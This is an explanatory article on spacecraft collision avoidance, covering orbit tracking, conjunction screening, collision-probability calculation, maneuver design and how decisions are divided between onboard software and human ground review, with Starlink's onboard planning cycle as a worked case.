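# Onboard autonomy and ground review in spacecraft collision avoidance

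## From a tracked object to an avoidance maneuver

Spacecraft collision avoidance means predicting when two objects in orbit will pass dangerously close to each other and moving one of them if the risk is high enough. Nearly all avoidance maneuvers take place in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 km, where a satellite circles the planet in roughly 90 to 130 minutes. Objects there travel at 7 to 8 km per second, so two on crossing paths can meet at more than 10 km per second, and even a marble-sized fragment can disable a satellite. Wattles (2026) reports in *Collisions in space are a growing concern* that more than 18,000 active and inactive satellites now orbit the Earth, the vast majority of them in low orbit, and that the number has more than doubled in six years.

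Traditionally, a group of people on the ground has decided whether a satellite moves. Some operators, the organizations that control satellites, now leave that decision to software, either in a control center or aboard the satellite. In the older process, sensors track the objects, and analysts predict their orbits. A screening center compares the predictions and warns operators of close approaches. Specialists assess the risk, managers decide whether to act, and engineers design a maneuver. The screening center checks the new trajectory, the control team sends the commands, and the satellite fires its thrusters.

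### Tracking and prediction

Most operators depend on a catalog that the US military keeps. Its ground-based radars and telescopes track objects in low Earth orbit down to about 10 cm across, according to UA.News' *US military granted SpaceX access to sensitive data*, a summary of a Guardian report. *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), a slide presentation from the US Department of Commerce's Office of Space Commerce, gives a figure of about 600,000 for objects larger than 1 cm. Most of these are too small for the catalog, and operators cannot maneuver to avoid objects that nobody tracks.

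A radar pass measures where an object was at one moment. To predict where it will be in five days, analysts fit an orbit to many such observations and project it forward using models of gravity, sunlight and air drag. Drag causes much of the error in low orbit because the upper atmosphere expands when the Sun is active, and nobody can forecast that expansion well several days ahead. A small error in drag grows into a large error in position along the object's path. A useful prediction therefore includes a covariance, a statistical description of the uncertainty in the predicted position and velocity. The standard deviation, σ, describes the position uncertainty in any one direction. The true position along that direction lies within one σ of the prediction about two-thirds of the time.

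The quality of orbit data varies widely. The public catalog lists orbits in a compact format called two-line elements. *Operational Collision Avoidance at ESOC*, by Funke, Bastida Virgili and colleagues, which describes the practice of the European Space Agency (ESA) up to 2018, puts the catalog's error at several hundred meters to several kilometers. The catalog includes no covariance. The military's more precise solutions are typically accurate to within a few tens of meters, but access to them is restricted. UA.News reports that in 2026 SpaceX, which has about 11,000 Starlink internet satellites in orbit, became the first company to get data from the most accurate protected version of the catalog, in exchange for access to its satellites' sensors.

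An operator often knows its own satellite's position more accurately than the military does, for instance from an onboard GPS receiver, and only the operator knows what maneuvers it has planned. It shares this information as an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions that accounts for those maneuvers.

### Screening and the eight-hour cycle

Screening means comparing predicted trajectories to find close approaches, known as conjunctions. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron does this every eight hours. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes the procedure. The squadron places a volume around each object, larger for a piece of debris than for a large working spacecraft whose orbit is well known. It then simulates the protected satellite's motion along its predicted path, typically for a week ahead, and records a close approach wherever two volumes intersect.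 It does this both with the operator's ephemeris and with the orbit it derives from its own sensor data.

Screening software first discards pairs of objects whose orbits cannot bring them near each other, such as two objects that always stay at different heights, because comparing every pair at every instant would take far too much computing. For each remaining pair, it steps through both trajectories to find the time of closest approach (TCA), then interpolates each object's position, velocity and covariance at that time. The operator receives these figures in a conjunction data message (CDM), the standard warning. One conjunction usually produces several CDMs because later screenings find the same approach again with newer data.

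The eight-hour cycle also limits how quickly an operator can maneuver with any confidence. The operator has to submit the new ephemeris for a planned maneuver and wait for the next run. Newman and Hejduk say that operators of self-maneuvering satellites need to allow 16 hours, in case the plan misses one run and has to wait for another. Ground sensors seldom track uncooperative objects above geosynchronous altitude (about 36,000 km), so for spacecraft around the Moon and Mars, NASA instead compares ephemerides that the operators provide.

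The United States intends to move the warning service from the military to a civil agency. A 2018 presidential directive gave the job to the Department of Commerce, whose Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). TraCSS screens every four hours and also checks trial maneuvers on demand. It returns the on-demand results within two to five minutes, according to Via Satellite's *Office of Space Commerce Releases Update to TraCSS Beta With On-Demand Screening* (2025), so an operator could test dozens of maneuvers between two military screenings.

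In late 2026 TraCSS is still a pilot. The office had planned to have a first version fully operational by January 2026, according to *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*, a SpaceNews report reposted on isstracker.pl. By August, uncertain funding was keeping it in the pilot stage, according to Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026). The White House had asked for $11 million for the office in fiscal 2027, against $52.5 million the year before. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* adds that the office was weighing user fees and a contractor-owned system. Congress has not settled the funding. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) describes talks on full-year budgets as apparently stalled, with stopgap funding due to expire on December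 11.

Operators have still kept joining. In April the pilot had 35 user organizations with about 10,700 satellites. By November it had grown to 90 organizations with more than 15,580 satellites, according to the office's web page, also titled *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). For now the military service runs alongside it. Under the plan in the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*, the military will eventually stop issuing routine warnings but continue to maintain the authoritative catalog. The office has not yet published a new schedule for this change.

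### From a warning to a probability

Once an operator receives a CDM, the responsibility is theirs. Judging the risk takes specialist knowledge, so many operators leave the analysis to someone else. NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis team (CARA) does this for the agency's uncrewed spacecraft, and a directorate at Johnson Space Center does it for the International Space Station and visiting vehicles. ESA's Space Debris Office serves the agency's own satellites and some outside customers. The European Union has a separate service, EU Space Surveillance and Tracking (EU SST), for operators in its member states. Commercial firms sell similar services.

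All of these analysts first want the probability of collision, Pc, which is the estimated chance that the two objects touch. At 10 km per second, the objects pass each other in a fraction of a second. Both paths are almost straight during that time, so the usual calculation needs only two dimensions, on a plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. The analyst adds the two covariances, assigns the total uncertainty to one object, and combines the two sizes into a single disk of radius R. Pc is then the probability that a point, scattered around its predicted position according to a two-dimensional bell curve, falls inside the disk.

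If the disk is small compared with the uncertainty, the probability density hardly changes from one side of it to the other. Pc is then close to the density at the center of the disk multiplied by the disk's area, πR². The density contains a factor of 1/(2πσxσy), the π cancels, and what remains is

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σxσy) · exp(−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²))

where x and y are the two components of the predicted miss distance in the plane and σx and σy are the combined uncertainties along them.

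If the combined radius is 10 m, the predicted miss is 500 m along one axis, and σ is 200 m in both directions, the first factor is 100/80,000, or 0.00125. The miss is 2.5 standard deviations, so the exponential is exp(−3.125), about 0.044. Pc is the product of the two, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 18,000.

Most operators act when Pc exceeds 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, according to Newman and Hejduk. In the example, Pc is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the operator would not move the satellite but would keep watching. If the predicted miss were 450 m instead of 500 m, Pc would be almost exactly at the threshold. The threshold is a conventional compromise between risk and effort, and some operators choose differently. SpaceX, for example, acts at a far lower Pc. ESA used 10⁻⁴ for years, but since 2016 it has set a separate threshold for each mission, using software that estimates how much risk a threshold would remove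 and how many maneuvers a year it would require.

Of 10,000 conjunctions that each have a true Pc at the threshold of 10⁻⁴, one on average would end in a collision. An operator that moves for all of them makes, on average, 9,999 unnecessary maneuvers and never learns which one prevented a collision. Funke and colleagues describe the same difficulty in measuring false alarms, since the only way to confirm that an alarm was genuine is to let the collision happen.

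### Why most warnings fade

Pc depends on what analysts know about an encounter. As the encounter approaches, new observations come in and the prediction has less time to drift, so σ shrinks. Suppose that in the example σ falls from 200 m to 100 m while the predicted miss stays at 500 m. The miss is now five standard deviations, and Pc drops by a factor of roughly three thousand, to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

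New data will shift the predicted miss from 500 m, occasionally towards a collision. If the original covariance was accurate, the possible later values of Pc, weighted by probability, must average out to today's value. A few of them can be very high (up to 1 in 200 in the example, if the new prediction is a direct hit), so the great majority must be low. With σ at 100 m, Pc exceeds the 10⁻⁴ threshold only if the new predicted miss is below about 280 m. Judged from the first warning, the chance of that is around 6 or 7 percent. In the remaining cases, Pc is below the threshold, usually by a wide margin.

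Funke and colleagues found that 86.5 percent of the conjunctions for which ESA received CDMs between 2015 and 2018 never reached an estimated risk above 10⁻¹⁰. Better data also lowers the estimated number of maneuvers. For Envisat, a large European Earth-observation satellite, the estimate from ESA's software at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ was 28 maneuvers a year with two-line elements and 4 a year with CDMs. These are model estimates, but the same software's results for another ESA satellite, ERS-2, agreed well with the number of maneuvers it had actually made.

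Better tracking can also reveal that a pass that looked harmless is dangerous. According to the public catalog in January 2010, a spent 3.8-ton Chinese rocket stage would miss Envisat by 1.39 km. After ESA had a German radar track the stage, the predicted miss distance fell to 64 m and Pc was 1 in 77. Very poor tracking can hide such a danger because a large enough σ spreads the probability so thinly that Pc falls.

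Analysts have so far found it hard to predict which warnings will fade. Flohrer, Merz and colleagues note in *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* that Pc can jump suddenly when new tracking data arrive. They also describe a 2019 ESA contest in which entrants used past warnings to predict the final risk of a conjunction. Largely automated, off-the-shelf machine learning did no better than naive forecasts, though some models did better than assuming that the last known risk would hold. So operators wait as long as they can while still leaving enough time to prepare a maneuver.

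### The decision and the maneuver

According to Funke and colleagues, when a conjunction's risk exceeds the mission's threshold at ESA, the Space Debris Office meets with the flight dynamics team and the people who operate the satellite. The office recommends whether to move the satellite and, if so, how far and in which direction. Mission management makes the decision. If the risk is still above the threshold at the last opportunity for a go/no-go decision, the maneuver goes ahead.

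Pc is seldom the only consideration at such a meeting. Newman and Hejduk warn that it is often not enough by itself, because the geometry of the encounter and the quality of the other object's orbit solution also matter, and a maneuver planned on bad data can make the approach more dangerous. The operator must also consider its own satellite, since thrusters can misfire and there may be few chances to communicate before the TCA.

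Designing the maneuver is mostly a search over possible burns. ESA's software varies the size, direction and time of the burn, and it can minimize the risk, minimize the change in velocity or maximize the separation, within limits the engineers set. The maneuver should bring Pc well below the threshold, because the next update could raise it again. When ESA acted at a threshold of 10⁻⁴, it aimed for a Pc below 10⁻⁶ after the maneuver.

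The new trajectory then has to go through screening, since a path that avoids one object may lead towards another. ESA checks it against a small local catalog of objects near its satellites, built from the CDMs it has received, for a quick first answer. It also sends the planned trajectory to the US military for a check against the full catalog. If a new conjunction turns up, the engineers redesign the maneuver.

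Once a plan passes, the control team turns it into timed commands and transmits them while the satellite is above a ground station, which lasts about ten minutes in low orbit. The satellite stores the commands and fires its thrusters at the set time. The team then measures the resulting orbit and issues a new ephemeris. Planning and carrying out a maneuver takes several hours even when everything is ready. In April 2014, when the newly launched Sentinel-1A was heading for a close pass with a dead NASA satellite, ESA's team confirmed the event and planned and screened a maneuver within 20 hours, although nobody had yet tested the satellite's thrusters in space.

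### What a maneuver costs

A single avoidance maneuver uses little propellant. To avoid the rocket stage in 2010, Envisat changed its speed by 4 cm per second, which gave a vertical separation of 100 m, and then made an equal burn in the opposite direction to return to its planned ground track. For a satellite of about eight tonnes with ordinary hydrazine thrusters, each burn would use roughly 150 grams. But hardly any satellites can refuel, and propellant used for avoidance can't be used to maintain the orbit or to bring the satellite down at the end of its life. Mission planners therefore estimate the number of avoidance maneuvers before launch and add fuel for them. Flight teams also try to combine avoidance with burns already needed to maintain the orbit.

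Lost service can matter more. A satellite may have to turn away from its target to point its thrusters, and an imaging or radar instrument may stand idle until the satellite is back in position. Flohrer and colleagues emphasize the expense of people and infrastructure, since experts have to be available around the clock and operators have to reserve extra time at ground stations. Much of that expense arises whether or not the satellite moves, so even false alarms cost money.

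Every maneuver also affects other operators, who screen their satellites against an outdated trajectory until they receive the new ephemeris. The avoidance path can also create new conjunctions, so Flohrer and colleagues want each maneuver decision to account for these secondary events as well as the original one.

### Damage beyond the two owners

Because fragments from a collision endanger other satellites, an operator cannot choose a threshold just by weighing these costs against the value of its own satellite. In 2009 a working communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a defunct Russian one, Cosmos 2251. ERS-2, which belonged to neither owner, made no avoidance maneuvers in 2008 or 2009 but four in 2010, mainly because it passed twice through the clouds of debris from that collision, as Funke and colleagues report. Fragments at such altitudes can stay in orbit for decades, and any of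 them may hit something else and produce more.

An operator that declines to move saves its own propellant and service time while other operators carry part of the risk. Newman and Hejduk hold that operators have a duty to protect the orbital environment as well as their own spacecraft. They also point out that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequence, and that Pc measures only likelihood. Most operators compute Pc and assume that any collision would be a disaster. A conjunction between a tiny satellite and a 10 cm fragment can have the same Pc as one between a large satellite and a spent rocket stage, but the second collision would leave far more debris. They suggest that as orbits become more crowded, estimates of how much debris a collision would create could help operators choose which conjunctions justify a maneuver.

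## What "onboard", "automated" and "human in the loop" mean

Engineers usually call a satellite autonomous if it plans and carries out its own maneuvers. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) warns that this usage can mislead because it leaves out whether the satellite has current data and whether anyone else learns of its plans in time.

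"Autonomy" can refer to where the computation happens, whether a person approves each maneuver, or whether the decision uses current information from outside the satellite. These can vary independently. For example, software in a control center can order a maneuver with no person involved, and a satellite can plan a burn by itself and then wait for someone to approve it. "Onboard" is clearest when it describes where the computation happens, and "automated" when it describes any step that software completes without a person, wherever the software runs.

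A flight experiment with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites orbiting close to the Starlink constellation, combined onboard planning with outside information. According to NASA, Starling used a ground-based screening service built by SpaceX to accept responsibility for resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite. Starling's own software then planned and executed the maneuver. The planning was autonomous in the usual sense, but it relied on a service that held both operators' intended trajectories.

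### Does the place of computation matter?

Hejduk and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether the planning computer is onboard or on the ground if the satellite and its control center can exchange data almost continuously. The satellite's measurements and the data from other operators would be available in both places without delay, so either computer would have the same information, and the operator could share the resulting plan equally fast.

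Newman and Hejduk repeated the argument in 2024, citing the laser links that keep all the satellites of some constellations in contact with each other and with the ground. They hold that autonomy depends on outside information and on human review of individual actions. They add that some operators of large constellations had expected to fly safely without near-real-time outside information, but changed their minds as other large constellations went up.

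The argument is sound for a constellation with such links, but many satellites can communicate with the ground for only about ten minutes at a time. Angelini (2026), in *OB-ASTRA*, a presentation on an avoidance device for small satellites, notes that if a satellite misses its last contact before a conjunction, the ground cannot order a maneuver. A satellite with its own planning software could still move. Such software would also help a well-connected constellation if its links failed. At Mars, no link can meet the condition, because a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way.

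The ground also has more computing power than the satellite. *Advancing Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, by Cerrada, Cabral and colleagues, describes CREAM-IOD, a small ESA demonstration satellite that would test one avoidance system onboard and another on the ground. Its designers aim to launch it in 2027 or 2028. The onboard system can produce a plan within minutes from the satellite's latest measured position, but its algorithms are simplified to suit a small computer, so the designers leave the most accurate calculations to the ground. Without a continuous link to send the position down and the better calculation back, the operator has to choose between fresher data and a more accurate calculation.

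### Four ways to divide the work

Most designs split the work between the satellite and the ground. Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues compare four ways to do this in *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, an ESA-funded study presented in April 2025.

| Task | All on the ground | Onboard go/no-go | Onboard selection | Onboard risk and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
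| Finding conjunctions | Ground | Ground | Ground | Ground and onboard |
| Predicting the satellite's own orbit | Ground | Ground | Ground | Onboard |
| First risk calculation and decision | Ground | Ground | Ground | Onboard |
| Final risk check | Ground | Onboard | Onboard | No separate step |
| Designing the burn | Ground | Ground | Onboard, from preloaded burns | Onboard |
| Checking the new path for other objects | Ground | Ground | Onboard | Onboard |

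With an onboard go/no-go, the ground team designs a burn and uploads it. Closer to the conjunction, the satellite recalculates the risk from its latest measured position and either makes the burn exactly as uploaded or does nothing. It does not need a full simulation of gravity and drag for this, because the ground also sends it state transition matrices. Such a matrix, Φ, turns a small deviation from the predicted orbit now into the deviation it will cause at the time of closest approach:

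δx(TCA) ≈ Φ · δx(now)

Here δx is a list of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. If the satellite finds that it is 20 m ahead of its predicted position and moving slightly too fast, one matrix multiplication gives its new expected position at the TCA.

With onboard selection, the ground uploads several burns and the satellite combines them. This works because the combined effect of small burns is very nearly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one preloaded burn would shift the satellite by 200 m along its path at the TCA, and another would shift it by 60 m upward. Combining half of the first with all of the second would shift it by 100 m along the path and 60 m upward. The ground team has chosen the preloaded burns but has not screened that particular combination, so the satellite has to check the new path itself.

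In the last arrangement, the satellite calculates the risk and designs the burn itself, with no preloaded maneuvers. The ground regularly uploads a small catalog of nearby objects, and the satellite can add any that its own sensors detect. Most of the screening stays on the ground because comparing orbits across a full catalog of about 28,000 objects takes far more computing than a satellite has available. The ground must also intervene if the planned burn would cause a new conjunction before the original one, because the simplified onboard models cannot optimize maneuvers for several conjunctions at once.

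Angelini's device would work in much the same way. It would weigh 1.6 kg and handle risk assessment and maneuver planning onboard, with a companion system on the ground to help if needed. In 2026 its developers were still consolidating the design and had not yet built an engineering model.

### Computing onboard, then waiting for the ground

Oliveira and colleagues exclude the arrangement in which the satellite designs the maneuver and the ground then validates or overrides it. Earlier ESA projects had shown them that delays in a ground-based process come from procedures, limited opportunities to send commands, safety margins, data processing and human decisions. They argue that any ground step after an onboard one brings back nearly all of these delays and costs. So in each of their designs, the ground finishes its part before the satellite acts.

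Planning onboard with review on the ground can be slower than doing everything on the ground, at least when review is slow. A plan made on the ground needs only one contact, to upload it, while a plan made onboard has to be sent down for review and the answer sent back up. If the review takes longer than a ten-minute pass, the answer must wait for another pass.

But Newman and Hejduk describe a review loop that fits into a single contact, for satellites without continuous links. The satellite sends down its maneuver plan, and the control center turns it into an ephemeris, submits it for screening, and sends the results back up before the pass ends. In the Starling experiment, the target for screening was less than one minute. If the satellite had a pass at the right time, automated validation could therefore avoid much of the delay that Oliveira and colleagues describe, so their objection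 is much stronger against a review that has to wait for people.

They also treat validation and override as one option, although the two cause very different delays. A satellite that needs validation cannot move until the answer arrives. With an override, it moves at the planned time unless someone sends a command to stop. Cerrada and colleagues report that satellite operators emphasized the need for a fast, highly available channel to abort automatically calculated maneuvers, and the CREAM-IOD designers judged it indispensable. Lourenço and Muntean co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is probably about what each design was for.

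An abort channel is useful only if the ground can reach the satellite at almost any time. For CREAM-IOD, the designers chose a terminal that can relay messages through the Iridium satellites instead of a large network of ground stations. The terminal also serves for late commanding, which means sending a plan at the last workable moment. NASA's handbook of best practices (2026) calls it imperative that automated systems be able to pause or abort any maneuver on command from the ground, wherever the maneuver was planned. For example, another object might unexpectedly turn up on the new path, or the people handling a conjunction with another active satellite might have agreed on a different plan.

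### The European levels of autonomy

European space agencies and industry associations maintain common engineering standards through a body called ECSS. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) defines onboard autonomy as the ability to manage operations without intervention from the ground for a given period. It sets out four levels for routine operations:

- **E1:** Controllers run the satellite in real time. It stores commands only for safety.
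- **E2:** The satellite carries out a stored schedule of commands that the ground has planned.
- **E3:** The satellite responds to events and can run stored procedures, so its actions depend on what happens.
- **E4:** The satellite works toward a goal and changes its own plan to reach it.

An ordinary avoidance maneuver needs only E2, because the ground uploads it as timed commands. An onboard go/no-go decision fits E3, because the risk calculation determines whether the burn happens. Designing the whole maneuver onboard to meet a goal, such as keeping Pc below a limit, fits E4. Selecting from preloaded burns falls between E3 and E4. These matches are approximate because ECSS did not write the levels specifically for collision avoidance.

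The levels also describe only what the satellite can do, not who has authority over it. An E4 satellite might have to wait for a person's approval before every burn, and an E2 satellite might receive all its commands from ground software that nobody supervises.

The standard also requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. In normal operation, a function that the ground has disabled must stay off until the ground enables it again. Each mission also sets a minimum ground reaction time, in hours, and the satellite's design may not depend on a faster response. If a mission set this time at 12 hours, a design that needed someone on the ground to approve a burn within three hours would break the rule.

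### Approval, veto and pre-authorization

The simplest way to distinguish the forms of human control is by what happens if nobody responds. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the satellite stays on its path until a person approves the maneuver. Under a human veto, or "human on the loop", the maneuver goes ahead unless a person stops it. Under pre-authorization, nobody reviews the individual maneuver, because the operator has already approved all maneuvers of a defined kind.

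The difference is clearest when the link to the ground fails. A satellite that needs approval will stay on a path that may lead to a collision, even if its own plan is good, while one that acts unless vetoed will make the burn even if someone on the ground has spotted a mistake in the plan. Which is worse depends on how likely the collision is and how often the software's plans are wrong.

A human veto also requires more than an abort command. Someone has to see the plan in time, know enough to question it, and get the command to the spacecraft. NASA's recommendation covers the ability to abort, but an operator could build in that ability and have nobody watching. In practice, the maneuvers would then be pre-authorized, though the ground could still abort them. Ground software might also send the abort command automatically, which would be an override but not a human veto.

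Under pre-authorization, people still make the decisions, but they make them earlier and for a whole class of cases. An operator might let the software act whenever Pc is above 10⁻⁴, the burn is smaller than 10 cm per second and the new path passes screening. All other cases would go to a person. The on/off control that ECSS requires lets the operator grant or withdraw this permission.

One satellite can operate under several of these arrangements. Hejduk and colleagues planned the Starling experiment so that people would monitor the automated system and have "kill switches" to stop it. To get enough test cases, they would lower the threshold for action far below the usual Pc of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, so that the system could be tested on real conjunctions that carried little risk. People would handle any conjunction above the usual threshold manually, outside the experimental system.

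### Three hard cases

A ground pipeline can run without a person in it. Cerrada and colleagues describe the ground half of CREAM-IOD as a "fully autonomous approach from ground". Software would assess the conjunction and design a maneuver, and automated planning and control systems could schedule the upload. The parent project's prototype already did part of this in 2025. According to ESA's *CREAM* (2025), it ran on the ground and could issue alerts and generate maneuvers for the control center to carry out. According to the documentation of Satcat, a collision avoidance service, some operators already let ground-based or onboard software execute maneuvers based on set thresholds.

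Such a pipeline can have excellent outside information, because warnings and other operators' ephemerides arrive on the ground. If no person reviews the plan, the pipeline runs on pre-authorization, even though the satellite itself needs only E2. A decision made on the ground is therefore not necessarily made by a person. If someone watches the pipeline and can stop an upload in time, it becomes a system with a human veto.

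**A preloaded maneuver that the satellite may cancel.** A person can approve a specific burn hours ahead and authorize the satellite to cancel it if newer data show that the danger has passed. Who makes the final decision depends on what the satellite does if it cannot recalculate the risk, perhaps because its navigation receiver has failed. If it makes the burn unless a new calculation rules it out, it follows the person's decision by default. In the version that Oliveira and colleagues describe, the satellite makes the burn only if its own calculation finds it necessary, so the person has approved an option and the software makes the final choice.

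Canceling a burn can put a satellite on a path that other operators don't expect, even if staying in the current orbit seems cautious. The satellite's operator may already have shared an ephemeris that includes the burn, and others will have planned around it. NASA therefore recommends that operators carry out an automated maneuver as announced unless safety requires a change, and that they quickly submit a new ephemeris if the burn does not happen as planned.

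**A satellite that moves and reports afterwards** uses onboard computation under pre-authorization. Nobody on the ground knows about the maneuver in time to veto it, although the operator could have disabled the function beforehand. Other operators don't know the satellite's plan either, even if it has good data about their spacecraft. NASA warns that an operator who does not know about another's planned maneuver may plan one as well, and that the two together could cause a collision.

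Starlink satellites come close to this case, since they finalize their plans onboard and send them down at the next reasonable opportunity. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a satellite in its working orbit typically makes the burn within about five hours of finalizing the plan. The ground can learn of the plan before the burn, but military screenings are eight hours apart, so the next one may come after the burn. If the plan reaches the ground only after the burn, the operator can still disable the function before the next maneuver and other operators can correct their predictions, but none of them could check the path before the satellite flew it.

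## How a satellite plans its own avoidance maneuver

Starlink is by far the largest fleet whose satellites plan their own avoidance maneuvers. Hejduk and colleagues, four of whom work at SpaceX, described the onboard process in 2023. A Starlink satellite measures its own position with a satellite-navigation receiver, but it has no catalog of other objects. When SpaceX began launching the constellation, no screening service could exchange data with it quickly, so the satellites had to plan safely for hours at a time using old data.

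### Starlink's planning cycle

SpaceX's solution was to collect far more warnings than a satellite needs. The military screens a very large volume around each satellite, so the conjunction data messages (CDMs) cover almost everything that will pass near its path, including objects at harmless distances. SpaceX uploads these messages to the satellite, which uses them as a local map to check its current path and any new path that stays well inside the screened volume.

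Most Starlink burns have nothing to do with collisions. In its working orbit, a satellite has to stay inside a small box, defined relative to the rest of the constellation, and often needs a small burn every day to do so. While it climbs to that orbit or descends from it, it follows a master trajectory uploaded from the ground. The onboard software plans these routine burns and the avoidance burns in one cycle, which it repeats about every ten minutes:

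1. It computes the satellite's current position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. It checks whether the satellite will stay in its box or close enough to its master trajectory. If not, it plans one or more burns.
3. It compares the resulting path with the uploaded CDMs.
4. If any conjunction is too risky, it changes the path and checks again, until it finds one that passes.
5. It sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

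The routine planner may revise the plan only for times more than 12 hours ahead, or 3 hours for a satellite that is climbing or descending. Within that window, the plan is locked, and only the collision avoidance function can change it. The lock prevents routine adjustments from altering a path that other operators have already screened against.

### One conjunction through the cycle

Suppose that a debris fragment will pass a Starlink satellite in 40 hours. According to the uploaded CDM, it will miss by 1.1 km, with a combined uncertainty σ of 250 m in each direction. With a combined radius of 10 m, Pc is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is below the threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ that SpaceX (2026) gives in a July report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), so the satellite does not maneuver to avoid the fragment. In the same cycle, the software predicts that the satellite will drift out of its box,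 and it schedules a small burn for six hours before the TCA.

Eighteen hours before the TCA, the burn is 12 hours away and the routine planner can no longer change it. Seven hours later, SpaceX uploads a new set of CDMs. New tracking has reduced σ to 200 m but moved the predicted miss distance to 500 m. Pc is now 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the usual threshold of 10⁻⁴ but about 180 times SpaceX's threshold. With σ at 200 m, the satellite has to pass at least 820 m from the fragment to meet SpaceX's threshold.

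The avoidance function finds the problem within about ten minutes and starts to alter the locked burn. A longer burn would increase the miss distance to 850 m, but it would also take the satellite dangerously close to an old rocket stage two hours later. The software rejects that path and varies the size, time and direction of the burn until it finds a path that is safe from both objects. It then finalizes the plan and sends it to the ground, and the satellite fires its thruster about five hours later.

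The new path might lead to another risky approach the next day. The software checks only the next 12 hours for such approaches, so the satellite may have to make a second avoidance burn once the approach falls within that window. Hejduk and colleagues say that SpaceX accepts these follow-on maneuvers. The short window keeps the problem small enough to solve every ten minutes, but it leads to some extra burns.

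### What has changed since 2023

The main documented change is in the data that the satellites receive. SpaceX's January 2026 announcement, *Stargaze*, describes a tracking system that uses the constellation's nearly 30,000 star trackers, small cameras that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. The cameras also record other objects crossing their view, about 30 million times a day. SpaceX combines these sightings into orbits and issues CDMs within minutes, so the local map can be much more current than the eight-hour military screenings allow.

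SpaceX reports that in late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 km from another company's satellite, whose operator was not sharing its ephemeris. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite made a burn that cut the predicted miss distance to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change and sent out new CDMs, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance maneuver within an hour of the detection. This is a company's account of a single success with its own product, but it shows the onboard cycle working with much newer data than the 2023 design assumed.

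According to SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, screening usually takes less than a minute after an operator submits a trajectory. The company opened the service to outside operators on August 25, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* reports that SpaceX had also joined the test phase of TraCSS, the planned civil warning service.

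### What people still decide

People at SpaceX set the risk threshold as a matter of policy, and the satellite can calculate whether a path meets it. The threshold affects every maneuver. In the example, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ requires a miss distance of 450 m, while 3 × 10⁻⁷ requires 820 m. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance.

SpaceX also plans the master trajectories on the ground, sometimes weeks in advance. Its *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) explains how the company keeps climbing and descending satellites away from the International Space Station and the Chinese station Tiangong. The company defines a zone around each station that no planned trajectory may enter. The zone extends 5 km above and below the station, 40 km to either side, and 1,000 km ahead and behind. Software constantly monitors the planned trajectories and alerts the operations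 team if one enters the zone. The team then replans, usually by having the satellites leave their parking orbit earlier, by a week in the worst case.

Such alerts are hard to avoid because stations maneuver too. If a station raises its orbit by 1 km a week before a Starlink satellite crosses its altitude, the predicted separation along the orbit changes by more than 1,000 km. The onboard cycle looks only 48 hours ahead, so it could not plan around that change in advance. It is a second layer of protection against close approaches that ground planning did not prevent.

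Humans seem to have become less involved in individual avoidance maneuvers. In 2019, David Goldstein of SpaceX said that ground controllers double-checked the satellites' decisions, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. A later safety plan, quoted in Tesmanian's *SpaceX’s Starlink Orbital Space Safety Plan*, states that satellites can assess risk and plan maneuvers "without human input", with people "in an oversight role", but it does not say that anyone reviews each plan.

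SpaceX staffs a telephone line for other operators around the clock, and urgent emails page its collision avoidance team. By default, the Starlink satellite is responsible for moving, but if the other operator prefers to move, staff can command the Starlink satellite to stay on its path without thrusting.

On-call staff can still miss a message. In September 2019, ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite that SpaceX was testing in a low orbit with automatic avoidance switched off. SpaceX had decided not to maneuver when the estimated collision risk was 1 in 50,000. When the estimate rose to about 1 in 1,000, a fault in the paging system kept the on-call operator from seeing the messages.

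### Designing a burn on a small computer

The cycle depends on fast calculations because the software may have to test many paths before one passes. The collision probability itself is quick to compute. Oliveira and colleagues tested four methods on more than 1,000 CDMs from ESA, using an established method as the reference. The best method led to no wrong decisions at the thresholds they considered. They expect it to take about 5 milliseconds on a Zynq 7030, a small processor for embedded systems.

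Finding a good burn is harder, since the software has to choose its time, direction and strength. One approach starts from how many standard deviations separate the satellite from the other object at the TCA. If m is that number, m² replaces the sum in the exponent of the earlier formula for Pc, which becomes

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σxσy) · exp(−m²/2)

For a given covariance and object size, a target Pc is therefore equivalent to a target m. In the example, a Pc of 3 × 10⁻⁷ requires an m of about 4.1. With σ at 200 m, this gives the 820 m that the satellite needed.

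A state transition matrix, the same tool that the onboard go/no-go design uses, converts a small change in velocity now into a change in position at the TCA. If δv is the change in velocity, the resulting shift, measured in standard deviations and squared, is

δm² = δvᵀ A δv

where A is a three-by-three matrix that combines the state transition matrix with the covariance. Some directions of thrust produce a much larger shift than others. The best one is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find almost instantly for a matrix of this size.

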